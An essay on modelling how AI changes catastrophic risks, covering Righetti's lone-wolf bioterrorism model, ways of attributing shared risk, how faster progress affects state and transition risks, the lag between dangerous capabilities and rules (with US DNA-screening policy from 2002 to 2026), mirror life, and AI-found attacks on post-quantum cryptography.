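Forecasters can separate cause from evidence more easily if they say which step of an attack AI would change. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a model of this kind, limited to epidemics started by "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. Righetti counted an outbreak as an epidemic if it killed more than 10,000 people within three years.

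Righetti imagined AI that passes two thresholds. In a randomised trial, it would raise the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could make an influenza virus by ten percentage points. An expert panel would also have to judge that it could help to produce satisfactory plans for an attack. His model then goes through these steps:

1. Count the people in three groups: about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others.
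2. Estimate what share of each group could make a virus, and allow for those whom suppliers or the police would stop.
3. Estimate how many of the remaining people would try in a given year.
4. Multiply by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic.
5. Multiply by the number of deaths such an epidemic might cause.

| Quantity | Without the AI capabilities | With them, and no new safeguards |
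|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus without being stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly attempts per million able science graduates | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | About 1.0% |
| Deaths if an epidemic occurs | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The totals come from simulations that draw the uncertain inputs from ranges, so multiplying the rounded figures does not reproduce them exactly.

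The number of able people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly able people have no doctorate in biology and Righetti thinks such people are less likely to try than specialists are. He does assume that AI doubles the rate of attempts among them. Attempts may be rare today partly because the work is so difficult, so making it easier could lead more people to try.

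The model comes closer than the survey to Ord's subtraction. Righetti changes the steps that AI would affect and keeps the others fixed, so the difference of about 0.85 points is his estimate of a causal effect. That estimate depends on what he keeps fixed. For example, he leaves the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths unchanged, so the calculation omits any benefit from AI through faster vaccines or earlier detection. It also omits terrorist organisations and states, which AI might help too. It therefore covers only one harmful path, and AI's net effect on pandemics could be larger or smaller.

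Righetti's 90% range for the annual risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI capabilities and from 0.15% to 13% with them. Much of this uncertainty comes from inputs that both cases share, such as how many people would ever attempt an attack. If that number is low, both risks are low, but the risk is still higher with AI than without it, so the overlap between the ranges does not mean that AI might have no effect in the model. The model therefore estimates how many times AI multiplies the risk more precisely than it estimates the risk itself.

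Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, at 0.1% without the AI capabilities and 0.6% with them.

The survey and the model both suggest that AI could multiply the risk by roughly five to seven, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Righetti co-authored the survey study, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run his review. The two projects also measured different things, since the survey set a higher death toll and did not limit the attackers to lone wolves.

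*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes the method further by having experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for each step at several levels of AI capability. Developers could then look up the estimated risk when a model reached a new level. The researchers advise against spending effort on steps that AI can hardly change, such as those whose probability was already close to 100%.

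All these methods rely on opinion because there are almost no attacks to count. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biology with computer security, where experts can consult decades of reports on breaches and software flaws. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that groups of experts disagree so much that even the starting estimates are uncertain. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

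Experience will not settle the question soon either. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and about 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would favour the low figure only slightly. It would take about 190 years without one to favour the low figure by ten to one, and AI would have changed many times by then.

### When AI and another cause reinforce each other

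Even perfect knowledge of every probability would not settle how much of a risk belongs to AI if AI works together with another cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the annual risk of a war depends on AI and on rivalry between two countries:

| | No rivalry | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| **AI** | 1.2% | 3.0% |

AI might add little to the risk of war between friendly countries, because their leaders would doubt an alarming report about each other, but the same report could lead rivals to war.

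Together, AI and rivalry raise the risk from 1% to 3%. If AI comes first, it adds 0.2 percentage points and rivalry then adds 1.8. If rivalry comes first, it adds 0.5 points and AI then adds 1.5. Either 0.2 or 1.5 points is a valid answer for AI's share, because 1.3 points of the increase appear only when both causes are present.

The Shapley value deals with this by averaging each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes can be added. AI's share is (0.2 + 1.5) / 2, or 0.85 points, and rivalry's is (0.5 + 1.8) / 2, or 1.15. The shares add up to the full two points, so the method divides the total among its causes without counting anything twice.

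But no policy would lower the risk by 0.85 points. If the rivalry continues, removing AI would lower the risk from 3% to 1.5%, a reduction of 1.5 points. Ord's measure gives this number because it changes one factor and leaves the rest of the world as it is. If the countries settled their differences first, removing AI would lower the risk by only 0.2 points.

Ord's measure has a different weakness, which is that its results for separate causes cannot be added together. Removing rivalry alone would lower the risk by 1.8 points, and removing AI alone would lower it by 1.5. These sum to 3.3 points, which is more than the entire risk of war. Removing both, through a treaty and a ban on military AI, would lower the risk by only two points.

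The Shapley average also depends on how an analyst divides up the causes. Suppose rivalry consists of hostility and a territorial dispute, and has its effect only when both are present. Counting them separately makes three causes instead of two and lowers AI's average share from 0.85 points to about 0.63, even though none of the risks in the table has changed. An AI company could therefore make itself look less responsible by splitting the other causes into smaller ones.

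For this reason, a share of a joint risk is a poor way to decide who is to blame. In the example, either government could truthfully say that most of the increase would vanish without AI, and an AI developer could say the same about the rivalry. Who should have acted differently depends on other facts, such as who knew of the danger and who could have reduced it most easily.

These numbers are more useful for deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Righetti puts the harm from his scenario at 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion, which is the sum OpenAI's safety framework uses to define severe harm. On his central estimate, a safeguard that removed a tenth of this risk would be worth about $10 billion a year, so a company could see that one costing far less was a good investment without knowing the exact probability. The estimate would be less useful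 for choosing between two safeguards with similar effects, because its uncertainty is much larger than the difference between them.

AI's total contribution to a risk is also a poor guide to the effect of partial measures. If removing AI entirely would cut the risk of war by 1.5 percentage points, halving the military use of AI might cut it by much more or much less than 0.75. Most of the danger could come from a single use, such as tracking the other side's missile submarines, and a general reduction might leave that use in place.

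## How faster technological progress changes total risk

The estimates so far cover AI's effect on one hazard at a time. AI could also speed up research in general, giving people the same vaccines, weapons and power stations years sooner. Whether that raises or lowers total risk depends largely on whether the danger comes from living with a technology or from introducing it.

### State risk and transition risk

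In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks. A state risk, such as the chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth, accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. A transition risk comes from a change, such as the first use of a powerful new technology. Delaying a transition by ten years doesn't by itself make it more dangerous, but it adds ten years of exposure to every state risk.

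McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses the distinction to assess the risk added by delaying superintelligent AI. Taking Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 per century for natural hazards, he finds that a one-year delay adds only 0.0001% of existential risk from them, which is almost no reason to hurry. Human-made state risks matter more. Ord's guess of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war within a century is about 0.05% a year, 500 times the figure for natural hazards, although most such wars would be global catastrophes, not existential ones.

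Nuclear war can be either a state risk or a transition risk. A false alarm like the Soviet one of 1983 is a state risk because it can happen in any year that missiles are on alert. If a country attacks because its rival is about to deploy a new weapon, the danger comes from the transition to that weapon.

### The effect of speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, worked out how acceleration affects each kind of risk. With a pure state risk, the annual danger depends only on the level of technology. As an invented example, suppose a civilisation spends 20 years at a level with a risk of 0.1% a year, then 30 years at a level with 0.4% a year, and then reaches technology that makes it safe. The accumulated risk is 20 × 0.1% + 30 × 0.4%, or 14%. If progress goes twice as fast, the accumulated risk falls to 7%, because the civilisation spends half as long at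 each level while the annual risks stay the same.

Accumulated risk slightly overstates the probability of a catastrophe, because a civilisation can end only once. If X is the accumulated risk, the chance of survival is e^(−X). In this example, that chance rises from about 87% to 93%.

The benefit of faster progress appears only after year 33, when the slower civilisation's accumulated risk passes 7%. At year 25 the faster civilisation has been through both dangerous periods and accumulated its full 7%, while the slower one has accumulated only 4%. A forecast that stopped there would make acceleration look harmful, even though it halves the total risk. Estimates for the next hundred years, such as Ord's, could mislead in the same way if the dangerous period lasts longer than a century.

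The result also depends on technology eventually making the world safe. If the annual risk never falls towards zero, a temporary acceleration cannot prevent a catastrophe. Stopping progress would not prevent one either, because a civilisation that stayed permanently at the first level, with a risk of 0.1% a year, would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000.

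For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the annual danger depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, here called z. The time spent at each level is proportional to 1/speed, so the total works out as follows:

total risk ∝ speed^z × (1/speed) = speed^(z − 1)

| z | Meaning | Effect on total risk of doubling the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the level of technology matters | Halves |
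| 0.5 | Speed adds some danger each year | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Each invention carries a fixed risk | No change |
| 2 | Inventions are more dangerous when they arrive close together | Doubles |

When z = 1, acceleration is like firing the shots in Russian roulette closer together, which doesn't change the chance of surviving them all. Acceleration raises total risk only if z is greater than 1. This could happen if, for example, two new gene-editing techniques arrived at once and a health agency could properly assess only one a year.

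The real world probably contains both kinds of risk. Suppose that at the present speed state risk adds up to 4% and transition risk, with z = 2, adds up to 1%. Doubling the speed makes each of them 2%, so the total falls from 5% to 4%. Quadrupling it cuts state risk to 1% but raises transition risk to 4%, returning the total to 5%. In this example the safest speed is twice the present one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (December 2025 version) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually positive and may easily be high, because dangerous technologies already exist and stopping would leave people living with them. Their result applies to a family of models, and nobody has measured z for the real world.

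It can be hard to tell which value of z fits even a familiar danger like nuclear war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a scenario in which the century from 1925 to 2025 is compressed into a decade, with more than one nuclear close call a year. The close calls speed up along with everything else, so their total number stays the same, as it would with z = 1. If nuclear war were a pure state risk, close calls would keep their old annual rate, and a tenfold acceleration would prevent nine out of ten. A constant annual rate seems right for false alarms from faulty sensors, but less so for crises that new weapons provoke.

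### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A smooth formula can fail to account for a single invention that is far more dangerous than the rest. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

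Bostrom illustrates this with an alternative history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. In that case, other physicists would have found the method before long even if Szilard had kept it secret, and eventually any science student could have destroyed a city.

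The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
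- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is a lower bar than existential catastrophe. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

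Faster progress gives only limited protection against a black ball. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous technique and closes when people can afford an adequate defence. If the chance of disaster is 5% a year while the vulnerability is open, shortening that period from 20 years to 10 raises the chance of avoiding disaster from about 36% to 60%. If the chance of disaster is 50% a year, the same change raises it from about one in a million to one in a thousand. People would then need the defence almost as soon as the technique appeared.

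Bostrom argues that general protection against inventions that let individuals kill on a vast scale would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, which in some cases would have to be in place before the invention is discovered. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* assumes that such inventions exist but disputes that this surveillance would help. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These measures are much less intrusive, but they protect only against dangers people have foreseen.

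### Whether richer societies become safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an economic reason to expect that the world could eventually become safe. In their 2024 model, new technology always increases the danger if policy stays the same. But people can reduce the danger by giving up some of what they could consume, for example by banning a risky industrial process or paying for pandemic detection. The annual risk is

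risk = k × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and k is a constant. The exponent α sets how strongly technology raises the risk, and β sets how strongly sacrifices reduce it. The model assumes that β is greater than α, which means that people could make the world safer by keeping their consumption level and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

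A planner then chooses x to balance consumption now against survival later. A poor society gives up no consumption for safety because it badly needs what it has. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less and people have a better future to lose, so they give up more of it for safety. The annual risk first rises and then falls, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve. Whether it falls quickly enough for long-run survival depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Such survival is possible in the model only if γ is greater than 1, and the paper uses 1.5, in line with macroeconomic estimates.

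In the paper's simulation, technology grows by 2% a year, the annual risk today is 0.1%, and the risk peaks in about 25 years. The chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden leap that put the world ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain would matter a great deal if the model were right, but it is small enough that a modest error in the assumptions could reverse it.

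The simulation also assumes that future governments will keep requiring large sacrifices to reduce risk. The annual risk rises by 2% a year before its peak, but the paper's formulas give a long-run decline of only 0.4% a year, so the risk takes about 170 years to halve. Most of the total risk therefore comes after the peak, over centuries in which people must give up a growing share of their possible consumption. At the long-run rate, that share would reach about 70% a century after the peak, although people would still be richer than at the peak.

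Actual policy looks very different. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. They consider this a large underestimate of the relevant spending, since it leaves out costs such as the consumption people forgo because of regulation. But they also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far less than they should, even by conventional economic standards. Spending on pandemic defences after Covid-19 supports that view, since it was disappointing even though rich countries had just seen how much a pandemic could harm them.

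Under poor policy, faster technological progress can raise total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable that faster research cannot change, as laws and institutions often do. The annual risk is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the annual risks add up to 2 over all future time and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, they add up without limit and the chance of survival is zero.

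According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad also objected that an earlier version of the model treated consumption as the source of the danger, while the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. The 2024 model addresses this by making risk depend directly on technology, but it still assumes that a society willing to pay for safety will become safe.

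Good policy can also make acceleration safer when inventions themselves are the danger. If people are already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration in the model lowers total risk as long as

z < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With the simulation's values, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5 instead of 1. It is higher partly because people can protect themselves against several dangers at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens costs about the same whether biologists are running one risky project or ten. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula gives too much weight to protections that people can share.

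They also stress that their results are not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. In the model, faster growth reduces risk largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner. The model therefore does not show that faster progress would be safe if regulation stayed light permanently.

### Evidence that AI speeds up research

The simplest argument for acceleration assumes that dangerous and protective technologies all speed up together. AI may speed up some more than others, so it matters which kinds of research it accelerates.

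MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, they estimated that the research effort available from AI was growing about 25-fold a year, because companies were adding computing power and running models more efficiently. AI contributes little at first, but once it contributes as much as all human researchers, total research effort would grow much faster. They thought AI was fairly likely to reach that point within a decade or two.

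A century of progress in a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones are used up and because adding more researchers at the same time brings diminishing returns. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. Growth could therefore be much slower and still be enough, but the argument depends on AI being able to do nearly all the mental work of research.

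The most direct evidence comes from AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, which implies that progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

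These figures are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

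Faster improvement in AI does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Human researchers could have produced the acceleration without much help from AI.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not accelerated significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and organisational investment. But the following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory,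 called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may conflict, or they may be based on different measures.

When AI writes most of a company's code, the company's research can still speed up much less than its coding. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, one participant considered a team that spends half its time on work other than coding, such as choosing questions and waiting for experiments. If each project needs fixed amounts of both kinds of work, even instant coding can at most double what the team produces.

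Mathematics has few such delays, because a mathematician can test an idea by trying to prove it, and a computer can check the proof. Nobody has to build or grow anything. AI has already had a large effect there. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four.

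### Technologies that need experiments and construction

The drug rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, shows how much slower physical research can be. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) reports that the first patient received it on 9 September 2026 in a Phase 3 trial, the large late-stage test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, until late 2029 or 2030. Designing the drug faster with AI would not have shortened that wait, because doctors still have to give it to patients and observe the effects.

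A simple formula gives the limit. If a share p of a project's time cannot be shortened and AI makes the rest s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

times as fast. Suppose a drug takes ten years, six of them in trials and approval. Making the other four years of work ten times as fast shortens the project to 6.4 years, an overall speed-up of about 1.6. Making that work instant would raise the speed-up only to about 1.7.

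MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, trials and equipment will slow progress. To allow for this, they multiply their estimate of the research effort needed for a century of progress by ten. They expect AI to design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations, and later to run experiments with robots. They also point out that progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come mostly from mathematics, computer science and computational biology. This is a fair defence of their forecast, but average progress is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. If software advanced by a century in a decade while medicine advanced by only ten years, overall progress would be very fast, but hospitals could still be poorly prepared for a pandemic.

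Physical limits can also slow the development of weapons. Someone who understands how a nuclear bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and producing either takes large, expensive facilities. Faster research therefore hastens dangers that depend mainly on knowledge more than it hastens those that depend on scarce materials.

Speeding up computer research but not physical work can lengthen a dangerous period, even when every technology arrives sooner. Suppose a technique for making a pathogen needs ten years of computer research, and a vaccine against it needs four years of computer research followed by eight years of trials and factory building. People are exposed for two years. If AI makes the computer research five times as fast, the technique arrives after two years and the vaccine after 8.8, so people are exposed for 6.8 years.

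Faster research can lower risk when the weapon requires physical construction and the defence does not. If a weapon takes two years of research and eight years of plant construction, AI that makes research five times faster brings it forward only from year 10 to year 8.4. A purely computational defence that would have taken 12 years would be ready after 2.4, six years before the weapon.

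## When dangerous technologies arrive faster than rules to govern them

The governance lag is the time from when a dangerous capability arrives until there are working rules or defences against it, and it can last years. If AI speeds up invention but not lawmaking, more dangerous technologies will lack rules at any one time.

### Why rules come late

The British scholar David Collingridge described the basic difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and changing it is expensive.

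Regulation of synthetic DNA has had both problems. In 2004, when building the smallpox virus from synthetic DNA was still very difficult, the US Congress made it a crime to synthesise the virus without permission. Congress acted early but defined the virus badly. The law covered any virus with at least 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the virus in the smallpox vaccine (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended repealing the law.

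New American rules for benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA, came after many were already in laboratories. The rules, issued in November 2026, apply only to newly made machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people could still misuse the older machines, according to Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back the older machines but doesn't require it.

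Legislation and treaties are slow even when the danger is obvious. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts 18 federal actions on DNA synthesis between 2022 and early 2026, compared with three from 2006 to 2018. But 14 of the 18 were bills, letters, reports and similar documents, and none was a law. Mehta and Hopkins note that Congress is passing fewer bills than ever, and that disputes over jurisdiction can stop even bills with bipartisan support.

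Good rules also need experts with time to write them. The first industry consortium on DNA screening, founded in 2006, relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Mehta and Hopkins report that staff and budget cuts have stalled important biosecurity work at the US health department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now has to write and test the new screening standards. In Wang's article, Drew Endy of Stanford University warns that NIST has a lot to do in little time, with uncertain funding.

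### The arithmetic of the lag

The average number of dangerous technologies without rules equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time rules take to follow. This relation, known as Little's law, holds for any steady flow. In a hypothetical case where one dangerous technology arrives per decade and rules take 15 years, the average is 0.1 × 15, or 1.5. If technologies arrive ten times as fast and rules still take 15 years, the average rises to 1 × 15, or 15, once the faster pace has lasted 15 years.

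Having 15 ungoverned technologies at once makes any given year about ten times as risky, but each one still goes without rules for 15 years, as it would with slower progress. If each carries a 0.2% annual chance of catastrophe until its rules arrive, it adds 15 × 0.2%, or 3%, to the accumulated risk at either pace. Ten such technologies add 30%, and faster progress only packs that risk into fewer years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this case, in which each invention carries a fixed risk.

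Faster technological progress does extra harm if the dangers interact. If ten technologies are each dangerous for 15 years and arrive a decade apart, each overlaps only with the next, for a total of 45 years across all pairs. If they arrive a year apart, every pair overlaps, and the total rises to 510 years. During an overlap, one danger can make another worse. For example, a hospital would struggle to treat victims of an engineered pathogen if attackers had also found a new way to shut down its computers.

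Acceleration also does extra harm if it overloads the people who write the rules. Suppose governments can finish at most one set of rules every three years. This limit never matters if one new danger appears per decade. If one appears every year, rules for the first still take 15 years, but rules for the second take 17, the third 19 and the tenth 33.

| Ten dangerous technologies | One per decade | One per year, fixed lag | One per year, overloaded governments |
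|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for rules | 15 years | 15 years | 24 years |
| Total overlap between pairs | 45 years | 510 years | 750 years |
| Accumulated risk, without interactions | 30% | 30% | 48% |

In this example, overload lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from about 74% to 62%, even before counting interactions. The calculation also assumes that rules keep working once they exist. In practice they go out of date, so faster change would force officials to revisit old dangers while new ones were still unregulated.

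### Rules on screening DNA orders, 2002 to 2026

Companies that sell synthetic DNA make physical genetic material from a sequence on a computer. Screening an order means checking whether it contains part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The need for screening became clear in 2002, when three scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from published sequence data and commercially available pieces of DNA. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short piece of the smallpox genome and had it sent to a house in London.

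That December the federal advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that met them. According to Epstein and colleagues, a government working group preferred voluntary guidelines because officials could update them easily as the science changed and would not need to set up a regulator.

The health department published the guidelines in October 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes them as the world's first national guidance of this kind. They focused on the whole genomes of listed pathogens, and grew outdated as it became possible to rebuild such pathogens from fragments. The department didn't issue a revised version until October 2023, 13 years later, although ease of updating had been the main argument for voluntary guidance. Its notice in the Federal Register (2023) gave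 the spread of benchtop machines as one of the reasons for the revision.

In April 2024 the White House science office (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which gave funding agencies 180 days to adopt the requirement the advisory board had proposed in 2006. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it in January 2025. In May he signed a new order that gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In June 2026, more than 400 days after that order, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to ask whether a replacement existed.

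The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) summarises it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of genetic code) and report flagged orders. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that NIST will check screening systems against its own standards, whereas the government previously relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

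The advisory board's proposal will therefore have taken nearly 21 years to take full effect, and rules with penalties will have come 25 years after the poliovirus experiment. Screening gave some protection in the meantime. By 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently, which matters because a malicious buyer needs only one careless supplier.

The new policy leaves part of that gap open because it doesn't cover buyers without federal money. NTI points out that a company serving only such buyers has little reason to pay for screening. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, a bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026, would require the Commerce Department to regulate the security of DNA synthesis directly. In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening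 in an *Open Letter* (2026) carried by GEN, a biotechnology magazine. Congress had not passed a law by the time the new policy appeared.

Other countries are no further ahead. According to Mehta and Hopkins, Britain's guidance of October 2024 is voluntary, New Zealand's bill has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetic modification, and the European Union expects to adopt its proposed law in 2027. They estimate that a rule covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there.

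The rules may also lag behind the technology when they take effect. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that AI design tools could produce dangerous sequences unlike any on existing watchlists, and screening by similarity might miss them. NIST will maintain the list and the screening algorithm, so officials could respond without waiting for a new law.

### Mirror life, a warning before the danger existed

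Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms, and nobody has made one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues wrote in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that these bacteria might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect them either. The scientists thought the ability to create mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody make mirror organisms, and that funders refuse to support the work, unless compelling evidence showed that it was safe. They did not ask for limits on individual mirror molecules, which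 could make useful drugs.

Mirror life avoided the Collingridge dilemma because biologists could foresee the harm from what they already knew about immunity and ecology, and because no industry depended on the technology. Some of the scientists asking for restraint had been working towards mirror cells and were among the people best placed to build them. Synthetic DNA, by contrast, was already a useful commercial product in 2002. Few dangerous technologies will be as easy to give up as mirror life, which nobody sells yet.

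The warning gave governments time but did not bind anyone. The estimate of a decade also depends on the pace of research. If AI tripled the pace of the remaining work, it would take a little over three years, less time than American officials needed to replace the voluntary guidance on DNA.

### An AI-found attack on cryptography

Cryptography shows the difference between assessing a danger and removing it. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet, so governments and companies are moving to "post-quantum" methods. One leading group relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, because some lattice problems appear too hard even for quantum computers.

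Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a new quantum attack on some of these problems, as Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. The company shared its results with several cryptographers on 16 November 2026, and their panel published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on 30 November. The panel found that breaking NIST's current lattice standards would take vastly more computation with the new attack than with the best earlier ones, which were already far beyond practical reach. But the panel expected the new attack to improve, and the attack showed that enlarging these systems adds less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

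On 3 December, three days after publication, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. The expert panel had needed two weeks.

Replacing cryptography takes many years. NIST began its search for post-quantum standards in 2016. In 2024 it published the first ones and proposed retiring the older methods by 2035. Organisations have to find every device and program that uses an old method and replace it without interrupting their work. The CIRG panel advised them to continue switching, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. According to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026), Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast switch.

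Earlier in the year, cryptographers had abandoned a different system almost at once. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The newsletter qtonicquantum, in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, although Anthropic had told them about the attack in June. HAWK was only a candidate standard, so no customers had to replace it. Withdrawing a standard already in use would have been much harder.

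None of this was a global catastrophe, and the comparison with biology is imperfect because cryptographers could study a precise mathematical claim, while biologists would need experiments to judge many claims about a pathogen. But in both fields, people can know what to do years before most of them have done it.

### Speeding up protection

One response to the lag is differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to the dangerous ones they counter, so that the protective ones arrive first. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed a version that also called for slowing the dangerous ones down. The approach doesn't require deciding whether technological progress as a whole should go faster or slower.

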